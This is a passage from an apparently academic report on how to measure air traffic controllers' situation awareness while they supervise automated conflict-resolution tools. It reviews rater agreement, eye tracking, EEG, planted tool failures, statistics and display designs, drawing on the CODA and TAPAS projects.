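With only one observer, nobody can tell how much of a score reflects the observer rather than the controller. Two experts should therefore score the same runs separately. The simplest check is the percentage of events on which they agree, but this can mislead when most responses are acceptable.

Suppose two experts each score 40 scripted events, and each judges 36 responses acceptable and four unacceptable. They agree on 33 acceptable responses and one unacceptable one, which makes 34 agreements, or 85%. But two people who handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of events. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

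κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These experts' agreement is close to chance, because they agree on only one of the lapses that either of them saw. A test of monitoring has to find lapses, so reporting 85% agreement would hide a serious weakness.

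If one expert always rates controllers two points lower than another on a seven-point scale, an ordinary correlation between their ratings is perfect although they never give the same score. Researchers can account for such differences by using an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement. Even when two experts do agree, it may be because the controller's calm manner impressed them both.

### What eye tracking picks up

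An eye tracker films the eyes and many times a second calculates where on the screen the controller is looking. Software matches these points to the moving aircraft symbols and labels. A researcher can then measure how long the controller took to look at aircraft B after the tool sent it a descent instruction, how often they looked back, and whether their gaze moved between A and B. Unlike a query, eye tracking gives a continuous record and doesn't direct the controller's attention.

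The record shows only where the controller looked, and a controller may read B's level without connecting it to A. The recorded position can also be slightly off. At a viewing distance of 60 centimetres, a one-degree error moves it by about a centimetre, which may be enough to confuse A's label with C's in crowded traffic.

Eye tracking is better at showing that a controller doesn't know something than that they do. If the controller has not looked near B since the tool told B to descend, they cannot have read from its label that it is still at level 350. They might have learned this from the radio or a colleague, but a researcher can check recordings of those conversations too. A long look at B is weaker evidence that the controller knows its level.

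Frequent looks are also hard to interpret. The instructors who commented on SASHA_Q told Jeannot and colleagues that controllers normally check changing information repeatedly, but that repeated checks of unchanging information may mean a controller is struggling to keep the picture. They added that a controller may check repeatedly because they distrust the tool. Counting glances at B's changing level therefore doesn't show whether the controller is monitoring carefully, is confused or distrusts the tool.

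Another European project, AWARE, aims to track controllers' gaze and their use of the workstation, and to infer their goals and intentions, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Because the software would also model the traffic, it could compare what matters with what the controller appears to be attending to. The developers hope it will detect a loss of SA and help the controller recover. To test it, they would need an independent measure of SA, such as queries, at the moments when the software signals a loss.

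### What brain recording picks up

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record small voltage changes caused by the activity of many brain cells. Software measures the strength of rhythms at different frequencies and looks for patterns that accompany a particular mental state. In *Windows into the mind*, Hamann (2026) describes the use of EEG to study mental workload and fatigue, and considers it promising for the cockpit because it is objective, continuous and not very intrusive.

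Some of these states matter for monitoring. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked a stronger beta rhythm in part of the right frontal lobe to more boredom and drowsiness during tasks that require sustained attention. A drowsy controller is more likely to miss something. But a high vigilance reading doesn't show which aircraft a controller is watching, so an alert controller could be concentrating on the wrong pair instead of A and B.

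### The CODA project

CODA, a European research project that began in 2023, used body signals to help decide when a controller should hand over flights to an AI assistant. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) lists a headset with eight electrodes, five at the front of the head and three further back, and a device that records pulse and skin conductance. The researchers calibrated the sensors for each controller with data from an earlier exercise. Every minute, the software rated the controller's workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high.

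The platform document calls this equipment "mental model measurement sensors", but none of the four ratings describes the controller's mental model, such as which aircraft the controller believes are in conflict or what the controller expects the assistant to do.

A separate program forecasts the same four states from the expected traffic. Cañas and colleagues explain that it calculates workload by dividing the mental resources the traffic demands by those the controller has available. It expresses both as numbers of flights and adjusts the demand figure for complexity. Available resources start at 1.3 times the sector's peak capacity and stay there for ten minutes. After that, fatigue reduces them and stress temporarily increases them.

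For a sector with a peak capacity of 20 flights, the controller would start with resources for 26. Traffic equivalent to 13 flights would give a workload of 13/26, or 0.5. If the assistant took over the equivalent of three flights, the workload would fall to 10/26, or about 0.38. This assumes that those flights would add nothing to demand, but the controller may still have to watch them.

The final trial took place in Madrid in March 2025 with four controllers. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes scenarios in which traffic built up gradually, declined or peaked twice. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller approved each proposal to hand a flight to the assistant. At the higher level, the system assigned flights to the assistant automatically, and the controller could take them back. Yellow circles on the display marked the assistant's flights.

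Under CODA's plan for the trial, another controller at a second console played the AI assistant, which researchers call a "Wizard of Oz" test. This is a reasonable way to test an early idea about sharing work, but a human colleague may make more familiar decisions than a resolution tool would, and different mistakes. The simulator also became unstable when the team extracted live data from it, so they provided a separate application to record the controller's actions.

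Bonelli reports that EEG assessed all four states reliably in real time, but gives no accuracy figures. The forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. The weak vigilance forecast is a particular drawback for monitoring, where lapses of attention are a central concern. Cañas and colleagues say only that their simulation results "partially validate" the model's initial parameters.

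Bonelli also reports that SA improved in the trial. However, the project's evaluation scheme used purpose-written questionnaires to assess SA and sensors to assess the other states. The project's own summary reports only positive feedback from controllers on situational awareness (CODA). Favourable ratings from four people do not establish that they knew more about the traffic. Workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes partly to controllers learning the system and partly to their having to monitor the assistant's flights.

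Researchers could still use sensors like CODA's to study SA by combining them with queries. They could ask controllers about the traffic when the vigilance reading was low and again when it was high, with similar traffic each time. If controllers answered equally well both times, the reading would be useless as a warning that they had lost SA.

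## Testing awareness by making the tool fail

A controller who monitors a reliable tool may have nothing to do for hours, which gives an observer little to judge. Researchers can change that by making the tool fail at a moment they choose. A controller with good situation awareness should notice that the tool has missed a conflict or chosen a bad resolution, understand what is wrong and correct it before the aircraft come too close. This method tests the job the controller is there to do, and because researchers don't have to ask any questions, it need not hint that there is something to find.

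Durso and colleagues applied this idea to human mistakes. The people playing the pilots and the assistant had cue sheets listing errors to make, such as reading back an instruction wrongly or entering the wrong route, and when to make them. The researchers chose the kinds of error most often involved in real operational errors. They spaced the mistakes at least a minute apart and scheduled none in the first or last two minutes of each run. Observers timed how long each instructor took to correct them.

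Durso and colleagues suspected that such errors mainly test knowledge of the present, because the evidence is available as soon as the pilot makes the mistake. They left open whether anyone could design an error that tests foresight. Such an error is easier to design with a resolution tool. When the tool misses a future conflict between aircraft A and B, nothing on the display looks wrong yet, and the controller can find the problem only by projecting both paths.

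### Different failures test different knowledge

A tool can stop with an alarm, fail silently or do something that looks sensible but is wrong. The table applies each failure to the example, with two versions of the silent one.

| Failure | What happens at 4 minutes | What the controller needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Announced shutdown | An alarm sounds and the tool stops before dealing with A and B | The traffic, including which conflicts remain |
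| Silent miss | The tool keeps working but does not detect A and B | That A and B are converging and the tool has done nothing about it |
| False report of success | The tool marks the conflict as resolved but sends no instruction | That B should be changing level and is not |
| Plausible wrong resolution | The tool tells B to climb to level 360 | Why B is climbing, and that C is in the way |

An announced shutdown tests how well the controller knows the traffic, or how fast they can catch up. It does not test whether they were watching the tool, because the alarm reveals the failure. When the tool misses a conflict without warning, the task is harder, since the controller has to find the conflict and also realise that the tool has not.

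The wrong resolution is the hardest failure to notice, because B's climb does separate it from A. A controller who checks only that pair will find nothing wrong. If the tool asks for approval first, the controller may accept the climb without checking it. *Augmented Visual Feedback* describes such unchecked acceptance as a risk of giving operators a ready-made solution, for example when the system lacks vital sensor data.

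### How much time a recovery takes

Suppose that at four minutes the tool tells B to climb to level 360. B gets there at about five minutes, 1,000 feet above A but level with C, and will breach the minima with C at 7 minutes 53 seconds. The controller therefore has 3 minutes 53 seconds from the tool's instruction to prevent the breach. If level 370 is free, B can pass above C by climbing another 1,000 feet, which takes one minute at 1,000 feet per minute.

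The table works backwards from the breach. The times for understanding, deciding and instructing are illustrative, not measured, and noticing gets whatever is left.

| Step | Time allowed | Finished by | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that B's climb needs attention | 1 min 43 s | 5 min 43 s | The controller looks back and forth between B and C |
| Understand that B and C will conflict | 30 s | 6 min 13 s | The controller measures the distance between them |
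| Decide what to do | 20 s | 6 min 33 s | The controller checks for traffic at level 370 |
| Instruct the pilot, who starts the climb | 20 s | 6 min 53 s | Radio recording |
| B climbs to level 370 | 1 min | 7 min 53 s | Simulator's record |

This schedule has no safety margin. In their 2001 experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman found that monitoring delayed controllers' detection of conflicts in dense traffic by almost two minutes, which is more time than the schedule allows for noticing a conflict.

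Sending B back to level 350, the obvious correction, would restore the conflict with A, which begins at 7 minutes 23 seconds, half a minute before the conflict with C. A controller who does this has noticed the failure but not understood it, so a tester should score what the controller did as well as how soon.

The controller could also send B down to level 340, the resolution the tool should have chosen. But the descent from level 360 takes two minutes, and B has to be below A no later than 7 minutes 23 seconds. With the same allowances for the other steps, the controller would have to notice the problem by 4 minutes 13 seconds, only 13 seconds after the tool's instruction. A controller who notices later than that has fewer ways to recover.

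When the tool fails matters just as much. If it made the same mistake at 5 minutes 30 seconds, the controller would have only 13 seconds to notice it and still get B to level 370 in time. Many well-informed controllers would fail that test. If it made the mistake at two minutes, the controller would have 3 minutes 43 seconds, and even one who had not been following the traffic might find the problem. Researchers who study silent failures in automated cars classify them by how long the car would take to leave the road if the driver did nothing. Testers of resolution tools could likewise vary the time until the breach to find out how much time controllers need.

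Laboratory response times often cover only the first part of this sequence. In the simulation that Griffiths and colleagues used, a student who spotted a conflict clicked on the two aircraft, and the computer immediately told one of them to climb 1,000 feet. A controller would need extra time to choose a manoeuvre, check for a third aircraft and speak to a pilot, none of which the student had to do.

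### Experiments with tools that miss conflicts

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a decision aid for conflicts between aircraft in free flight, the same setting as their 2001 experiment. When the aid was reliable, controllers performed better and had a lower workload than without it. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

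This result supports the out-of-the-loop argument, and it is valuable because the participants were real controllers. However, it covers only one conflict, so it does not show how often controllers would miss an imperfect tool's errors. The aid also supported their decisions rather than acting for them, so controllers who only monitor might do worse.

An older experiment found much less harm. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch 16 aircraft for two hours and report any two at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had an aid that announced such pairs, but it missed two, one about 15 minutes in and one near the end. For these two conflicts, the 20 students with the aid made 35 of 40 possible detections, and the 20 without it made 36.

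The aid did slow them down at first. Students took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first conflict it missed, compared with 14.1 seconds for students working without it. For the later conflict the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the opposite, that reliance on the aid would grow over the session.

All nine undetected conflicts came in the last half hour, when five of the 20 students with the aid and four of the 20 without it missed one. Long monitoring therefore seems to have mattered more than the aid. But the experiment was too small to rule out that the aid made detection substantially worse. If the 80 results are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the aid's effect on detection runs from 16 percentage points worse to 11 points better.

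The students also had to check that a new altitude chosen by the computer would not cause another conflict. The researchers led them to believe that it sometimes might, but it never did. The experiment therefore never tested whether the students could catch a plausible wrong resolution.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which the tool failed only once for each of 192 participants. For one group, the software only highlighted conflicts and near misses. For another, it only resolved conflicts automatically. For the remaining two groups it did both, and either the resolution alone failed or the highlighting failed with it. The table compares the results with those of the group whose software only resolved conflicts.

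| What the software did | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved conflicts | Resolution | Baseline |
| Highlighted and resolved | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighted and resolved | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighted only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, participants also detected the failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner, which would be almost a quarter of the time allowed for noticing in the example. But when the highlighting failed too, they did worse than people who had never had it. Bowden and colleagues infer that participants relied too heavily on the highlighting to direct their attention. A trial in which only the resolution fails may therefore make a display look safer than it is, since missing data could disable both functions at once.

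The 42-point difference is surprising, because participants with highlighting alone still had to resolve every conflict themselves. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study showed no such disadvantage with highlighting, and they resolved conflicts the software missed sooner. Perhaps this is because their software failed six times, so they learned to look beyond the highlighted pairs. If so, an experiment with frequent failures may hide the kind of reliance that is most dangerous with a dependable tool.

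*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* tested 20 professional controllers in a simulation where the software malfunctioned during the last eight minutes. The software marked some conflicts as managed without resolving them, and sometimes predicted conflicts that made no sense. During this period, the controllers handled more than 15 aircraft on average, and up to three conflicts at once. Their performance was not significantly different from that in the earlier phases.

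The researchers did not report how many malfunctions the controllers caught, so this result does not show that they noticed them. The performance score was an expert's rating divided by the controller's own rating, then divided by the time the controller took to respond to an on-screen rating request. Halving the controller's own rating therefore doubles the score if the other two values stay the same. The malfunctions also always came last, after the controllers had practised for 16 minutes. A test of awareness should instead record when each controller discovered each malfunction and what they did about it.

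### Preparing people to take over

In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) of Delft University of Technology used questions about the traffic to keep people engaged until the software failed. The eight participants were staff members and students who knew the simulation but were not controllers. The software controlled all the traffic for 7 or 29 minutes, then an alarm sounded and the participants took over. They controlled the traffic manually for about four minutes and had four conflicts to deal with. The simulation ran at twice normal speed, and all aircraft flew at the same level, so participants could change only headings and speeds.

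While the software was in charge, a window beside the radar display showed a yes-or-no question roughly every 100 seconds, and participants had 30 seconds to answer. In some runs, the questions were about perception and comprehension, such as whether a particular aircraft was heavy. In others, they were about comprehension and projection, such as how long it would be before a conflict became critical. The window also kept count of right and wrong answers.

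Participants' workload jumped when the software failed. The jump was smaller if they had been answering the harder questions, especially after 29 minutes of monitoring. But the type of question had no significant effect on how close aircraft came, how long the collision alert was active or how many instructions participants gave. No aircraft breached the minima in any condition, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement in safety.

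Every participant answered questions in every run, so the study compares harder questions with easier ones and does not show whether either kind is better than none. A smaller jump in workload also does not mean that participants were more aware of the traffic. Kim and colleagues could not use the answers to check this, because some of the harder questions were unclear and participants guessed. They concluded that the questions may be too distracting for a working control room and might be more useful in training.

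If queries do prepare controllers to take over, they may recover better in a trial that combines queries with planted failures than they would in ordinary work. A tester can check for this by planting the same failure for some controllers who receive no queries.

### What a recovery proves

People who expect a failure look for one. Thackray and Touchstone told the students who had the aid that catching what it missed was an important part of their task, and they suggest that this may have kept the students attentive. Kim and colleagues also told participants that the software could fail. Some expectation is realistic because working controllers know that equipment fails, but they do not expect a failure within the hour.

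The first failure also changes how people respond to later ones. Kim and colleagues' participants said they trusted the software less when they had experienced an early failure first. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers, warns that people may become highly practised at handling a few types of failure if researchers keep repeating them. Researchers should therefore analyse each controller's first failure separately and, if they introduce more failures, vary the type and timing.

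Skill can also make up for poor awareness. When the alarm sounds, an experienced controller who has not been following the traffic may need only a few seconds to find A and B and tell B to descend. This recovery is useful, but it doesn't show that the controller was aware of the situation before the alarm. If the tool fails silently, a short-term collision alert can prompt the same recovery, so researchers need to record whether the controller acted before or after any alert. They can also stop a similar run just before the failure and ask the controller which aircraft need watching.

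A failed recovery is ambiguous too. The controller may have seen the problem but waited for the tool to correct itself, or the pilot may have responded slowly. An interview afterwards and evidence for each step in the time budget can help distinguish these cases.

A test also needs correct decisions that look unusual, because a controller who overrules everything will catch every failure. Suppose the tool makes ten bad decisions and ten good but unexpected ones. Maya overrules nine of the bad and eight of the good, while Paul overrules seven of the bad and one of the good. Maya catches more failures, but she is only 10 percentage points more likely to overrule a bad decision than a good one. The difference for Paul is 60 points, so he is much better at telling them apart. Griffiths and colleagues recorded such false alarms, and students with highlighting made more of them. Those students'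 faster recoveries may therefore partly reflect a greater readiness to intervene.

Average response times can also mislead if they include only the errors that participants caught, as they did in the studies by Durso and colleagues and Griffiths and colleagues. A controller who catches one failure in five seconds and misses three would look faster than one who catches all four, taking 20 seconds each. Measuring the share of failures that controllers recover from before the breach avoids this problem, because each miss counts as a failed recovery.

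### How many failures are enough

Suppose 12 controllers each face one planted failure and all 12 recover in time. If the true recovery rate is p, the probability of this result is p¹². That equals 5% when p is about 0.78, so with 95% one-sided confidence the true rate could be as low as 78%, which would mean controllers fail to recover in more than one case in five.

Supporting a recovery rate of at least 95% with the same 95% confidence requires 59 recoveries out of 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. With one failed recovery, the trial would need 93 planted failures. Which rate to require is a separate decision.

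Planting several failures per controller requires fewer controllers for the same number of tests, but results from the same person tend to be alike. If 12 controllers each face five failures and the correlation between one person's results is 0.25, the 60 tests provide about as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 30 independent ones. Even if all 60 recoveries succeeded, they would support a rate of only about 90%. The controllers would also come to expect more failures after seeing several.

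Waiting for natural failures is impractical. If a tool missed one conflict in every 100 hours of traffic, observing 59 misses would take about 5,900 hours. Researchers have to make failures much more common than in service, or recruit enough people to test each person only once, as Bowden and colleagues did.

Small tests are even less reliable for judging individuals. Durso and colleagues scored four errors in each scenario, so each error an instructor noticed raised their score by 25 percentage points. Instructors who caught more errors working alone did not tend to catch more with an assistant (correlation −0.18).

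A trial with only 12 controllers can give good reason to reject a tool or its display, even though a perfect result would not be enough to show that monitoring is safe. If controllers really recovered from 95% of failures, three or more failed recoveries out of 12 would occur in only about 2% of such trials.

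## What visual analytics adds to the controller's picture

Whether a controller catches a tool's mistake depends partly on what the screen shows. A radar display shows the traffic from above and gives each aircraft's level as a number. The controller must work out in their head which aircraft will meet, which levels are free and what each possible instruction would do. Visual analytics uses interactive displays that calculate and draw this information, so that a person can examine a problem and its possible solutions. Developers hope these displays will keep controllers informed even when a tool makes the decisions. But controllers may not take in what is on the screen, so a better display does not guarantee better situation awareness (SA).

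### What radar leaves to the controller

Controllers today commonly have a "conflict and risk display" beside the radar, according to *Design and Evaluation Study of Visual Analytics Decision Support Tools* (Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues, 2022). The display plots each pair of aircraft in conflict by the time and distance left before they breach the separation minima. Current systems do not predict whether sending an aircraft to a new level would cause another conflict.

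The researchers wanted controllers to be able to explore solutions in two ways. A "what if" test shows the effect of a manoeuvre, such as aircraft B climbing to level 360, before anyone gives the instruction. A "what else" comparison shows the other possible manoeuvres alongside that one. Both mainly support comprehension and projection, the two levels of SA that radar supports least.

### Which turns and speeds are safe

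For one selected aircraft, a solution-space diagram marks the headings and speeds that would lead to a breach with the surrounding traffic. Everything outside the marked zones is a possible solution. Take B at four minutes, before the tool has acted:

1. A is 28 NM west of the crossing point and B is 32 NM south of it. Seen from B, A is √(28² + 32²) ≈ 42.5 NM away, in a direction 41.2° left of north.
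2. A circle of 5 NM around A covers arcsin(5/42.5) ≈ 6.75° on each side of that line. B will enter the circle if its motion relative to A, as someone on board A would see it, points between 34.4° and 47.9° left of north.
3. B flies north and A flies east at the same speed, so B's relative motion points 45° left of north, inside that range.
4. Because the speeds are equal, each degree that B turns changes the direction of its relative motion by half a degree. B therefore has to turn about 6° left, to pass behind A, or about 21° right, to pass in front.

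The diagram would mark a zone 27° wide, with B's heading inside it, close to the left edge. A controller could see immediately that a small left turn is enough. Slowing B would also work, but it would take a reduction of almost 50 knots. The zone grows as the aircraft approach each other, so the diagram also shows how quickly the options are disappearing. At six minutes, B would need to turn 13° left or 45° right, even ignoring the time a turn takes.

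The diagram covers only B's current level, so it does not show C. If B were at level 360, C would block all headings from about 19° left to 5° right, including the small left turn that works at level 350.

### Which levels are free

A time-altitude view plots each aircraft's level against the time remaining. At four minutes, it would show A and B at level 350 and mark their breach 3 minutes 23 seconds ahead. A "what if" test of level 360 would show a new breach with C, 3 minutes 53 seconds ahead, while a test of level 340 would show none.

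The view can also show which rates of descent are fast enough. B has to descend 1,000 feet before the breach would begin, which requires at least about 300 feet per minute if it starts down at four minutes and about 720 if it starts at six.

| Question at 4 minutes | Solution-space diagram for B at level 350 | Time-altitude view |
|---|---|---|
| Is B in conflict? | Yes, its heading is in the marked zone | Yes, with A in 3 min 23 s |
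| Which turns would resolve it? | At least 6° left or 21° right | Not shown |
| Is level 340 free? | Not shown | Yes |
| Is level 360 free? | Not shown | No, because of C |

A controller could use either view to choose a resolution, but one who is monitoring a tool needs to know whether the views would reveal the tool's mistakes. If the tool sends B up to level 360, a time-altitude view that includes C shows the error immediately. If the tool misses the conflict between A and B, however, a display that lists only the conflicts detected by the tool won't show it either.

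A solution-space diagram calculated directly from positions and speeds would still mark B's heading as unsafe. However, the controller has to select B to see the diagram, and has little reason to do so without suspecting a problem. To reveal missed conflicts reliably, a display would have to calculate conflicts independently of the tool and show them automatically. If the display and the tool are not independent, they may fail together, which made people miss more failures in the experiment by Bowden and colleagues.

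### The TAPAS tool and its display

The European project TAPAS combined visual analytics with an AI tool that could act by itself. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) reports on the project's two exercises, one in resolving conflicts and one in planning traffic flows. Both covered all three levels of automation, from support to automatic action.

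The conflict tool used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its choices. The developers trained it on data from Barcelona's en-route sectors for all of 2019, including flight plans, radar tracks and controllers' instructions. It projected each flight 10 minutes ahead, along the flight plan if the aircraft was following it and along the actual course if not. Another component checked whether each aircraft was carrying out its resolution, so it could have detected if B failed to descend.

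The tool received new data every 30 seconds and chose from a short list of actions: one level up or down, a turn of 10° or 20° either way, a speed change of 7 knots, or a direct route to a point on the flight plan. In the example at four minutes, turning B 10° left would make it pass 6.5 NM from A. Neither right turn would be enough, and slowing B by 7 knots would only increase the closest distance from 2.8 to 3.1 NM. But the tool could make further changes at later updates.

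At the ordinary rate, B descends 500 feet during the 30-second interval, so the tool's check on B could be that far behind. A controller who waited for the tool to report a problem might lose half a minute of recovery time.

The display consisted mainly of two tables. The first showed the aircraft in each conflict, their levels, when the breach would begin and end, the closest point of approach, and a severity score. It also listed any earlier resolution that had caused the conflict. For example, if the tool had sent B up to level 360, the entry for B and C would have listed that climb as the cause. The second table ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the problem. Controllers could hide columns they did not need. A separate 3D map showed the conflict in the horizontal and vertical planes.

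The severity score was the sum of a measure of how much of the required separation would remain and a measure of how fast the aircraft were approaching each other. Aircraft A and B would keep 57% of the required 5 NM, and at four minutes they are closing at about 11.3 NM per minute. A conflict between B and C at level 360 would have almost the same values but begin half a minute later. Controllers therefore also need to know the time to each breach to decide which conflict to handle first.

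### Three days with controllers in Madrid

Spanish controllers who knew the airspace tested the tool in a three-day real-time simulation. They worked two upper sectors of the Madrid centre, Domingo and Toledo, one at a time, with traffic recorded on three days in summer 2019. They used SACTA, Spain's operational control platform, and a simulated pilot answered their calls. No planner controller took part, so the exercise did not test how two people would share the information on the display.

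At first the tables were on a second screen. The team later moved them onto the radar screen, and the controllers found this very useful because they no longer had to look away from the traffic. The change also matters for SA, because a controller reading about aircraft A and B on a second screen may miss what aircraft C is doing on the radar screen.

Valle and colleagues report that the controllers quickly learned to use the tables. They found the conflict alerts and proposed actions very useful, but the drawing of the conflicting trajectories told them nothing that radar did not. They expected to need only these fields:

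- the identity of the aircraft in conflict;
- the time until the conflict;
- the separation at the closest point of approach;
- the best resolution;
- when or where the aircraft should return to its flight plan.

The controllers wanted the display to show one resolution by default and let them look for others. This leaves less to read, but it hides the comparison with the alternatives. A controller who sees only "B descend to level 340" does not learn that C blocks level 360. The controllers also wanted the tool to follow basic rules, such as not exceeding an aircraft's maximum altitude and preferring a descent for a flight that already plans to descend.

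Controllers judged the information sufficient, even when they disagreed with the tool. They still tended to accept a resolution that worked, including one the tool had already carried out automatically. Their disagreement is some evidence of situation awareness, because a controller who would have solved a conflict differently has presumably thought about it. But a controller can also dislike turning one aircraft without having noticed another.

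Most of the controllers said that conflicts often left them little time, and that more information would not necessarily have improved the understanding they could get from their own experience. The tool looked 10 minutes ahead, in which time an aircraft at 480 knots covers 80 NM, but it detected conflicts only in the active sector and at the border of the next one. This may be one reason the controllers had little time.

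The verdict also relies on experience, so it may not apply as well to later controllers if they have less practice separating traffic themselves. The participants considered the first two levels of automation feasible, but were divided about the third because they feared that monitoring would eventually make them lose their skills. They also wanted the system to tell them when it malfunctioned, and they wanted enough training to take over.

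Valle and colleagues made the tool malfunction in some runs at the third level. In each of these runs, the controller noticed and took over the remaining conflicts. The researchers say they expected this from well-trained controllers.

### Too much detail for the flow planners

The flow-management exercise took place several months earlier and concerned a different job. Flow planners work on the day before the flights and try to keep traffic in each sector within what its controllers can handle. The tool looked for hotspots, where traffic exceeded 110% of a sector's capacity (for example, more than 44 flights an hour in a sector with a capacity of 40). It then proposed delaying flights on the ground or limiting how high they could fly.

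The tool treated each flight as a separate decision-maker. It simulated a whole day in 10-minute steps, and at each step a flight could add up to 10 minutes to its own delay, until the delay reached a maximum. This method handles all sectors together, whereas planners normally deal with one overloaded sector at a time.

A neural network made these decisions, and its calculations are hard for a person to follow. The researchers therefore trained a decision tree, a series of simple tests that leads to a choice, to imitate the network. For a given flight and step, the tree provided reasons for the decision and reasons for an alternative. The planners could inspect these reasons on one screen while using their planning tool on another.

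Over three days, the first for training, the planners tried all three levels of automation with traffic from some of the busiest days of 2019. They found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to reach. They also complained of too much information, such as how the solution had developed at each step, of which a full day has 144. They thought this detail would probably be useful for training people and certifying the tool, but not during normal work.

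They wanted to know what a solution would do to each sector, how many flights it would affect and how much delay it would save. They also wanted assurance that the tool did not favour particular airlines or countries. At the second level of automation, they had to accept or reject a whole solution, even if it dealt with hotspots in several sectors and they objected to only one part.

At the third level, the planners wanted few explanations and expected to build trust by using the tool. They already rely on CASA, a EUROCONTROL algorithm that assigns delays without explanation. They did not have CASA in the runs meant to represent today's work, so they had to calculate delays by hand. Any comparison with those runs would therefore make the new tool look better than it would in practice.

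After this exercise, SESAR JU, the partnership that runs the SESAR programme, announced that the results helped confirm explainability as a key element of trust. After both exercises, Valle and colleagues concluded more cautiously that users cared less about explanations than about reliable solutions and seeing what a solution would do before making a decision. At the third level, where the human no longer makes the decision, the controller can see the consequences beforehand only if the tool displays its plan before acting.

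For conflict resolution, the researchers deliberately showed only what the tool detected, predicted and proposed, without a separate explanation component. The controllers thought they needed little or no further explanation, but they were predicting this without having tried such a component in that exercise.

### Did the controllers keep their awareness?

SESAR JU's project page, *TAPAS*, lists "Enhanced situational awareness and safety" as a benefit, but the published results only weakly support the claim about awareness. The one explicit finding about SA in the paper by Valle and colleagues is that the flow planners thought the display helped them maintain it. Those planners were working a day ahead and had no aircraft to separate. The paper reports that the controllers understood the conflicts quickly and had enough information.

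The researchers relied on questionnaires, debriefings and watching over participants' shoulders, which do not check a controller's picture against the simulator's record. A controller could read in the table that A and B will pass 2.8 NM apart and that B should descend, and sincerely report having understood the problem without knowing that C is above them. Valle and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend further research with more extensive indicators of human performance.

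The malfunction runs provide better evidence, because the controllers had to act. But Valle and colleagues do not report how many runs there were, how long the controllers took, or whether the tool failed silently or in a way that was obvious on the screen.

CORDIS's *Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System* lists a validation plan, which was to set out the criteria and "human-specific measures" for each exercise, and a validation report, which was to present the results. The paper by Valle and colleagues does not report the number of participants, a threshold for adequate SA or any scores. According to CORDIS, the simulations verified objective criteria as well as collecting expert judgement, but its summary gives no values for those criteria. It places the project at the first level of technology readiness and partly at the second, which is consistent with an early exploration of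 what people want from a display.

The project's coordinator, José Manuel Cordero, describes the outcome more cautiously than the list of benefits does. He says in CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* that observation and feedback showed "impressive user acceptance", which is a fair description because results like these concern acceptance more than awareness.

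To show that SA was maintained, the researchers would have needed a comparison, such as having the same controllers work similar traffic at the first and third levels of automation, with and without the tables, while answering queries about the traffic and the tool's plans. If the controllers knew as much at the third level as at the first, but only when they had the tables, the result could be attributed to the display. TAPAS gives good reason to run such a trial, since the controllers found the display usable and nothing in the malfunction runs suggested that they had completely lost track of the traffic.

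### Two displays tested on controllers and students

Zohrevandi and colleagues compared an ordinary display with two new ones they designed, both circular views of time and altitude. In ATL-Viz, time runs around the circle, as on a clock face, and distance from the centre represents altitude. RAD-Viz swaps the two, so altitude runs around the circle and aircraft move outwards as a conflict approaches.

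Both displays show each aircraft in conflict as a small symbol with two rings. The outer ring marks headings that would leave the conflict unresolved or create a new one, and the inner ring marks rates of climb and descent that would not resolve it. The displays therefore combine a time-altitude view with a form of solution-space diagram.

Fourteen licensed controllers with an average of 19.5 years' experience took part in the first study, seven with each display. Each controller answered ten questions about a traffic situation on the new display and the same ten on an ordinary radar with a conflict and risk display. They had to identify, for example, the level at which two aircraft would breach the minima, the most urgent conflict and the aircraft that would need the largest turn.

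Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts’ and Novices’ Decision-Making*, repeated the study with 45 students who knew nothing about air traffic control. They excluded seven as outliers for being slow, leaving 38. The table gives the median results for all ten questions.

| Participants | New display | Time, ordinary display | Time, new display | Errors, ordinary display | Errors, new display |
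|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 controllers | ATL-Viz | 547 s | 262 s | 4 | 0 |
| 7 controllers | RAD-Viz | 652 s | 453 s | 3 | 1 |
| 20 students | ATL-Viz | 457 s | 289 s | 5 | 1.5 |
| 18 students | RAD-Viz | 498 s | 265 s | 4 | 1 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the time saved by controllers using RAD-Viz. The improvement was large and appeared in people with very different experience. Students using RAD-Viz were faster than controllers using it, but students using ATL-Viz made more errors than controllers did. Zohrevandi and colleagues conclude that the benefits came more from the displays than from expertise.

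The method resembles the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), except that participants were not controlling or monitoring traffic while they answered. The results therefore measure how well they could find and interpret information when asked for it. That is part of SA, but it does not show what they would have noticed unprompted.

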